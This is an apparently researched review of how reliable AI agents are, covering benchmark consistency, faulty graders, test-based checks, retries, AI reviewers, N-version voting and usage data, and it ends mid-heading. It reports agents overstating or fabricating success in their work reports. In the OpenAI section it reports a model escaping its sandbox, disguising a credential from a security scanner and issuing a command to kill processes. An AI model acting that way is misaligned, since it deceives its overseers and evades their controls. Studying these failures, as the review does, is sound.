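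Two agents with the same best score can also differ greatly in how often they repeat it. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the best runs by Claude Opus and Alibaba's Qwen both scored 0.80, but Qwen's other runs scored far lower. Results varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent had more decisions to make.

It is less clear which differences between runs matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action but varied the order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers six models, 19 tasks and 1,140 runs, reports that agents usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools. Runs with unusual tool sequences were more likely to fail, while variation in the details had no significant effect. The finding about details may not carry over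 to a service desk, where the refund amount is one of those details and wrong amounts are the most common violation.

Cuadron and colleagues separate actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up. On τ-bench's airline tasks, each extra deviation in an action that changes something lowered the odds of success by up to 92%. Princeton's action scores treat a harmless extra lookup the same as an extra cancellation, so they may miss the differences that cause damage.

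Formal statistical tests can help to separate a real effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, use two kinds. For final answers, they use U-statistics, which average a comparison over every possible pair of runs. For whole sequences of actions, they use kernel methods, which start from a function k that measures how similar two runs are. One standard measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, compares a set of runs X on the original wording with a set Y on the new wording:

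MMD² = mean k within X + mean k within Y − 2 × mean k between X and Y.

If the rewording has no effect, runs from different sets are as similar as runs from the same set, and the result is close to zero. Shuffling the runs between the two sets many times shows how often chance alone gives a value as large as the observed one. On three benchmarks, Raj and colleagues found that comparing action sequences this way was far more sensitive than comparing success rates. Small changes to a task could make an agent abandon a strategy that it was capable of carrying out.

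## Wrong work that passes for right

An error rate depends on how the work is checked, which is why the faulty airline tasks made agents look worse than they were. For a coding agent, the check could be its own report, tests it can see, tests it can't see, or the judgment of the project's maintainers or the product's users. These checks can give very different results for the same code.

### The agent's own report

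The easiest way to check an agent's work is to trust its own report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the logs of what the agents had done, and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support.

They also studied 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted after users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) that the user wanted updated had not changed.

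The 37% isn't a failure rate for tasks, because some false claims are minor, such as a wrong count of to-do items, and an agent can also report unfinished work accurately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents may overstate success because training rewards work for looking finished. On easy tasks, agents tend to both do the work and say they did it. On hard tasks, the work takes much more effort, but claiming to have done it doesn't. If this explanation is right, agents' reports are least trustworthy on the tasks agents are most likely to fail.

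Asking agents how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models succeeded in 22% to 35% of tasks, and all three overestimated their chances. A second model can do better by checking the agent's report against the log. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of them. With detailed instructions on what to look for, it flagged 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But the code may still be wrong even if the report matches the log.

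### The same mistake five times

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often agents hand in work that doesn't solve the problem. Four models each attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times per task. A run counted as submitted if the agent handed in any patch (a set of edits to the code), and as resolved if the patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| | Runs submitted | Runs resolved | Tasks with five submitted patches, all wrong | Share of unresolved runs from those tasks |
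|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Mehta borrows two terms from psychological testing, where a measure is reliable if it gives the same result each time and valid if it measures the right thing. An agent that submits a patch in all five runs but never fixes the bug is "reliable but invalid". Its outcome consistency on that task is perfect, and anyone who checks only whether runs finish will also see a perfect record.

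In one of these tasks, the astronomy library Astropy was converting certain data to another type without telling the user. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would be removed in the future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

The five wrong patches for a task weren't identical. For GPT-5, their average textual overlap was 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. Part of that difference is expected because patches for the same bug usually edit the same part of the code, whether they are right or wrong.

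Flaws in the benchmark may also explain some of these failures. All four models failed the same eight tasks in every run, which Mehta attributes to bug reports whose obvious reading is wrong. But a bug report may also omit something that the hidden tests require, in which case the agents may have kept giving a reasonable answer.

Two attempts to prevent misreadings made little difference. GPT-5 resolved the bug in 46% of runs when it first had to state its understanding of the bug, and in 44% when it first had to write a failing test. Mehta also gave the agents reports of ten bugs that had already been fixed. Every model edited the already correct code in at least 60% of runs, and only GPT-5 often recognised that there was nothing to fix.

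### Visible and hidden tests

An agent that misunderstands a task tends to write tests based on the same misunderstanding. If it wrongly thinks the job is to add a warning, it will probably test for the warning. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. The agents could write and run their own tests but never saw the results of the hidden tests. They passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of complete features worked at the end. In 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

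Agents' tests may also be too weak to detect anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that agents had written and projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix worked.

Tests that somebody else wrote are better than the agent's own, but an agent that can see them may pass them without doing the whole job. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed the hidden ones.

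Hidden tests miss some wrong work too. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that the benchmark's grader ran only the test files that developers had changed for the original fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the grader failed. Mehta describes resolved patches as passing the full test suite, so the success rates Mehta gives may be slightly too high.

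Wang, Pradel and Liu also used a language model to write new tests that could tell an agent's patch from the developers' own fix. These tests found different behaviour in 29.6% of passing patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, but in a sample of these patches, 28.6% were certainly incorrect. One of the incorrect patches was meant to stop a false error message about imaginary coordinates, but it skipped the check whenever a certain option was off, so coordinates that were imaginary also got through. Overall, the researchers estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which raised the reported success rates by about six percentage points. The tools they studied are now old, so the share may be different for current agents.

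Other hidden tests reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the instructions, while others check so little that incomplete work passes. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

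### Counting tests as if they were runs

Some evaluations also miscalculate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. Researchers estimate it from n runs, of which c succeed. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that instead sets n to the number of unit tests (small tests of individual parts of the code) in a single run and c to the number that pass.

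Suppose one patch passes four of ten tests and another passes two of five. Neither patch works, but the formula gives the first a pass@5 of 1 − C(6,5)/C(10,5) = 0.976. It gives the second exactly 1, because all five of its tests are drawn, including the two that pass. The formula gives credit if any drawn test passes, even though a run fails if any required test fails.

Jiang and colleagues report that the mistake raised scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured this on invented data in their own evaluation software, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is elsewhere. Their corrected metric is called "reliability@k", but it still gives the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Someone who can run the agent only once needs the single-run success rate.

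Even without the formula, the share of tests passed is a poor measure of whether an agent did its job. In a small trial on five real bugs, Claude Code passed 80% of the tests on average but fixed only one bug. On one of the five, the Astropy bug described above, it passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but failed both tests of the fix. An agent that changed nothing would have averaged 93% on these five tasks, because most of the tests check things that already worked.

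### Security flaws in working code

Functional tests check that software does what its users want, but attackers may use it in ways those tests don't cover. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters by removing the code around 150 real security flaws and asking agents to rewrite it. Each flaw gave three tasks: writing a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security.

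Six agents passed the hidden functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure in only 25.1%. In one task, Kimi K3 rewrote a service that imports files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 functional tests. But the code read the uploaded files with a parser that carries out instructions hidden inside them, and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same parser.

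The share of insecure code should be much lower than three quarters in agents' ordinary work, because every task behind these figures comes from a place where the original code had a flaw, and the researchers favoured the hardest cases. On the other hand, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that security tests can't cover every possible attack, so although failing one proves that a flaw exists, code that passes them all may still be unsafe.

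Agents write insecure code partly because nobody asks them for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's work that was both functional and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by 16 or 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly changed. The added sentence helped much less with flaws such as revealing private data, probably because an agent can't tell from the code alone which data is private.

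### Maintainers' review and real use

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can catch problems that no test covers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

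The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower under review than under the automatic grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about eight, although these tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths to measure horizons well.

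Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but others worked and had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the software would misbehave. Objections to working patches aren't always a matter of taste, though. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that reviewers had raised, such as compatibility, into automatic tests, and many repairs that passed the functional tests failed these.

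The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better. To check whether the grader also rejected valid work, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found that it had done so on only one of 27 issues.

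Measuring software after a change is accepted can reveal failures that reviewers missed. *Merged, Not Measured* measured the effects of 30 of the agents' accepted performance fixes. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. A slow program still works, so users may never report this kind of failure.

### When and why runs go wrong

Most of these checks happen after a run has ended, but the mistake often comes much earlier. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks. The runs used three harnesses and seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 1,184 of them failed.

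For each failed run, the researchers identified the step where the agent made its decisive error, the step after which it never got back on track, and the step where the first visible sign of trouble appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each one against the log. The median failed run had 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The median point of no return was around step 12, and the median first sign was around step 16. The typical error therefore stayed hidden for about ten steps, not counting runs in which no sign ever appeared.

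In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong place. It discovered the problem only at step 23, when it tried to save the work.

This early onset doesn't mean that the first steps are much riskier than later ones. If every run had 27 steps with the same risk of failure at each step, and 66% of runs failed, as they did here, the median failure would come at step 10. Mixing easy and hard tasks would move the median even earlier.

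Zhao, Li and colleagues call 58% of the decisive errors "epistemic", meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. For example, one agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder because "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights, wasn't installed, so it put the folder somewhere else. Another 33% of the errors came from missing knowledge or skill, and 9% came mostly from obstacles in the environment. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which made wrong assumptions easier to spot than they would have been during the run. A model that read only the first part of each log caught at most 29% of the runs that had already passed the point of no return.

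In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one mistake and recovered from it. The agent acted on at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before they became unrecoverable. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually after the run was already unrecoverable.

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, sort failures by how the run ended instead of by what set it off. They ran three small open models in six harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classified all 1,100 failures:

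| How the run failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent got stuck in a loop or ran out of budget | 35% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 33% |
| The agent claimed success without adequate checks | 13% |
| The agent edited none of the right files | 12% |
| Communication with the harness broke down, or the environment failed | 7.5% |

Only the last category separates failures of the harness or its surroundings from failures of the model's work, but the harness also affects the other categories. Loops and exhausted budgets caused 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in one harness and 32% in another. Its success rate ranged from 19% to 63%.

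In the same figures, 43% of the failures were probably easy to see, because the runs looped, ran out of budget or broke down and left no usable patch. The other 57% ended with a patch that might have looked finished. Two AI reviewers assigned the categories and initially agreed on 71% of runs, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Which way each check errs

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is p, a check catches a share d of the failures, and it wrongly rejects a share r of the correct work. Then

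measured failure rate = pd + (1 − p)r.

If hidden tests catch 90% of failures and reject 3% of correct work, an agent that truly fails half its tasks will appear to fail 46.5%. An agent that truly fails 2% will appear to fail 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. With these tests, the measured failure rate is too low for agents that truly fail more than about 23% of their tasks and too high for agents that fail less often.

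| Check | Main mistake | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | Accepts unfinished or wrong work | Much too low |
| Tests the agent wrote or can see | Miss whatever the agent misunderstood | Too low |
| Hidden functional tests | Miss security flaws and untested behaviour, but reject some valid work | Usually too low for weak agents, possibly too high for very good ones |
| Maintainer's review | Rejects some code that works | Probably too high as a measure of broken code |
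| Behaviour in service | Misses faults that no user has triggered or noticed | Too low, especially at first |

The size of the bias also differs between agents, so the choice of check can change which agent ranks higher. In Mehta's data, GPT-5 scores 100% and Gemini 70% if submitting a patch counts as success, but GPT-5 scores 44% and Gemini 50% if the patch has to pass the tests.

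## Whether more computation makes an agent's work more reliable

Extra computation can reduce an agent's failures in three main ways. The agent can retry until a check passes, use a second run to review the first, or do the whole task several times and choose the result by majority vote. These methods help less when the extra runs repeat the first run's mistakes.

Suppose a run costs $1 and takes an hour. Ten attempts in parallel cost $10 and still take an hour. An agent that makes them one after another can stop at the first success, which saves money but may take up to ten hours. Producing three versions in parallel and voting on them costs $3 and takes an hour, plus the time to compare them. A review can't begin until there is work to review, so it always adds time, and any repairs add more.

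### Trying again until a check passes

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), there is an exact formula for retries with an imperfect check. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the check accepts correct work, and f the chance that it accepts wrong work. An attempt produces correct work that passes with probability a = tc, and work of any kind that passes with probability s = tc + f(1 − c). With up to N independent attempts, the chance of handing in correct work is

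(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the share of passing work that is correct, and extra attempts at the same task can't change it.

For example, suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The check rejects 90% of wrong work and 3% of correct work.

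| Attempts allowed | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Nothing accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 5% | 46.5% | 9% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% | 27% | 16% |
| 10 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 23% |

With ten attempts instead of one, the agent succeeds about one and a half times as often but submits over four times as much wrong work. The retries turn visible failures into both successes and silent failures. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where almost half of the work that passes is wrong.

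*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern in real programs. When the researchers penalized wrong code that passed the tests, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

A check can also catch a smaller share of errors when the agent improves. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of short programming problems. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because the better model's mistakes were subtler. How well a check worked on an old model may therefore not predict how well it will work on a new one.

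### What extra attempts gained in practice

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using computation on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with a fairly small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

| Method | Bugs fixed | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 | 41,000 |
| Up to three rounds of checking its own work | 184 | 189,000 |
| Independent retries | 221 | 131,000 |
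| Eight attempts | 234 | 276,000 |
| Guided search with a stricter test | 264 | 133,000 |

When the agent checked its own work, it took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and fixed no more bugs. It left its code unchanged in 78% to 85% of these checks. Eight attempts fixed 45 more bugs than one, but each additional fix took about 5,200 steps, compared with about 220 per fix in a single attempt.

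The most successful method ran each test on the code with and without the patch, and gave no credit for tests that passed both times. It also used the results to decide where to look next, so this way of testing accounts for only part of the gain.

Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to write better tests. The median number of assertions per test, the statements that make a test fail when a result is wrong, rose from 0 to 11, and the share of wrong patches that the model's tests rejected rose from 70% to 87%.

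### A second run as reviewer

A separate reviewer may catch mistakes the author missed, but AI reviewers accept a lot of wrong work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a recheck of the labels.

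Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected 6% of the correct ones at both settings. Higher effort raised the average cost of a review from 4 to 12 cents and the median time from 22 to 49 seconds. When the researchers repeated 20 of the high-effort reviews, no verdict changed, so repeating a review with the same model would probably help little.

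A 12-cent review can still be worth having. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, the high-effort review cuts the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%. The reviewer may be better than these figures suggest, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the bug report may not require what the stricter test checks. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose harness includes this kind of review, though the results are not very favorable to it.

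AI reviewers did better in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug confirmed by people. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. An average review cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on two large private codebases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so someone still has to decide which comments matter.

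More computation helped these reviewers, but the added cost varied widely. Raising a smaller model's reasoning effort increased its score from 36% to 57% at 23 times the cost. Using several agents improved performance by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. A prompt that encouraged more exploration improved performance by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more.

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data on competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges, and taking the majority of nine judgments worked no better than using one. On a set of hard science questions, nine judgments raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

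### The failure rate of a three-version vote

In a three-version vote, three programs receive the same input and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. Let p be the chance that each version fails on a random input. If the failures are independent, exactly two versions fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one that works. All three fail with probability p³. Counting every case with two or more failures as a failed vote, the failure rate is

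3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, which is more than 30 times better than a single version.

Suppose a fifth of each version's failures occur on inputs where all three fail. Those inputs are 0.2% of the total, and the vote fails on every one of them. The remaining failures are independent and add about 0.02%, so the vote fails about 0.22% of the time. This is less than a quarter of the single-version rate, but about seven times the rate expected if all failures were independent.

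Correlation matters even more when the versions are more reliable. If p is 0.01% and all three versions still share a fifth of their failures, the vote fails almost 700 times as often as the formula predicts. However small p is, the vote fails at least a fifth as often as a single version. If p is above 50%, voting makes failure more likely. For example, three independent versions that each fail 60% of the time give a vote that fails 65% of the time.

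Testing can't easily settle whether very reliable versions fail independently. With p at 0.01%, the formula predicts three failures in 100 million inputs, and supporting that rate would take about 100 million runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at failure rates this low.

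### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simple missile-defence problem. The program reads radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program.

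Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because their programs rounded numbers. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that programs also failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. Two programs with different bugs can therefore still fail on the same inputs.

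The experiment found that versions didn't fail independently, but voting still reduced failures. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.07% for single versions and 0.004% for groups of three, about a 17-fold improvement. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs also found that failures weren't independent.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The harnesses ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 versions. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers.

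Of the 69 versions, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. The researchers excluded the other 21 because 12 runs failed to produce the required program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong answers. Shape of Code notes that the agents got no chance to fix rejected versions.

On the million inputs, 27 versions never failed, two failed between 10 and 99 times, 18 failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and one failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Some versions written by different companies' agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

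Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The published totals are exactly what would result if 18 versions all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on the remaining ten.

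The researchers then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups. Of the groups, 68% (11,844) never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents.

The average overstates the benefit of voting, because the worst version accounts for more than half of all single-version failures. Outvoting that version produced about four fifths of the improvement. Another 500 random tests would almost certainly have exposed it, using far fewer resources than running three programs. Of the groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two versions that never failed on their own.

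Voting in groups did little to reduce failures from the shared mistake. If 18 of the 48 versions had it, then 37.5% of single versions failed on the 419 inputs, and so did 31% of the groups, because they contained at least two of those versions. A vote among all 48 would have prevented these failures, since 30 versions got those inputs right. But if most versions had made the mistake, adding more of them would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

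### From one small program to ordinary software

The missile problem suits voting unusually well because its outputs are 241 exact values that a computer can compare, whereas two correct patches for the same bug may look quite different. Copies of an agent that issues refunds would have to propose refunds and agree on one before any of them acted.

The specification was also unusually clear, because an earlier project had exposed many of its ambiguities. Ordinary requests leave more room for several runs to make the same misreading. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 submitted wrong patches in all five runs on 19 of 50 tasks, so a vote among those runs could not have found a correct patch. *EGSS* (2026) uses the term "consensus errors" for cases where several runs agree on a plausible but wrong fix.

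Voting also didn't help on real bugs in tests by Mohsin and colleagues. The untrained model made eight attempts at each of 270 bugs. At least one attempt was correct for 46.7% of the bugs, but a majority vote chose a correct patch for only 30%, compared with 31.9% for the model's first attempt alone.

Another limit is that the students' programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson warn that many faults in large systems arise where the parts connect. They expected projects to write several versions of only their most critical functions. For agents, that might mean the code that calculates a payment or decides who may delete a database, where the right output is exact and a wrong one could do a lot of damage.

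The repetition with agents also covers only one problem, with one run for each combination of harness, model and language. The problem has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions in training. The exact failure rates are therefore weak evidence about other software, but other evidence supports the finding that agents share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

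When several models vote on an answer, choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups chosen this way with other groups of similar ability. The more diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, and on that benchmark these groups also left more questions unanswered.

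## What records of everyday use and surveys show

Unlike benchmarks, in which researchers choose the tasks, records of everyday use show what people ask agents to do and how closely they watch them. But the records include only the mistakes that somebody notices, while a benchmark's grader checks every result. The companies that sell agents also hold most of the records.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

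OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built to work on one problem for very long periods misbehaved when some of the company's staff began using it. OpenAI's existing pre-release tests hadn't caught these kinds of misbehavior, and the company paused access.

Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model's actions. The new model often kept trying, and in one case it found a way out after an hour. It also disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't detect it. Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time, so they can miss a sequence like this, where each step can look harmless by itself.

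OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it, and gave users more ways to see what the model had done. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. One of them was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

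OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't use this result to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Tasks finished with and without help

In September, OpenAI reported how often agents had succeeded at its researchers' tasks from January to July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If people tend to abandon sessions that are going badly, many of those tasks were failures and the published rates are too high.

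OpenAI's November report uses an updated method and counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the remaining tasks may also have succeeded after a person corrected a mistake halfway. If half of all successes involve some help, the total success rate is twice the unaided rate.

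Changes in what researchers delegate could account for part of the rise, because success varies between kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, the unaided success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. At those rates, agents given four monitoring tasks for every coding task would succeed at 68% of their tasks, and the same agents given the opposite mix would succeed at 36%.

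Agents that often need help can still be very useful. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. But some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop".

The Rundown AI also describes Anthropic's published estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate doesn't show how often Claude failed.

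### Why the rates are so far below benchmark horizons

Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours in November, yet OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The curve is rough because it is based on only two points, but Naam also finds a large gap. For the same models at 80% success, the horizons Naam projects from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

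Naam's explanation is that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. Benchmark designers need results that software can mark as right or wrong, so they favour clear-cut tasks, even within programming. If this is the main reason, agents are far less capable at ordinary work than their benchmark scores suggest.

The other explanation is that the two kinds of horizon measure different things. METR times people with little prior knowledge of a project. Somebody who knows the project well may be five to 18 times faster, so METR's 27-hour horizon may correspond to only 1.5 to 5.4 hours for that person, a range that includes OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The same correction would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

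Some of the remaining gap may come from how OpenAI counts successes. A task that needed one small correction doesn't count as an unaided success, and some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

Differences in measurement could therefore account for most of the gap, but that depends on whose working time OpenAI estimated. If the classifier's estimates reflect how long a newcomer would take, the correction for familiarity doesn't apply and Naam's explanation becomes much stronger. OpenAI could find out by timing both newcomers and experienced staff on a sample of the delegated tasks.

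### How people supervise Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code sessions and on tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work before Claude stopped was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes by January, up from under 25 minutes in October.

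Anthropic compares these stretches with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It also warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long tasks take humans, while Anthropic's is how long the agent runs. An agent that finishes five hours of human work in 40 minutes would be consistent with both figures.

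New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

An interruption doesn't reliably show that an agent failed. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. OpenAI's intervention figures may also include many cases in which the agent hadn't made a mistake.

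### The share of actions that nobody can undo

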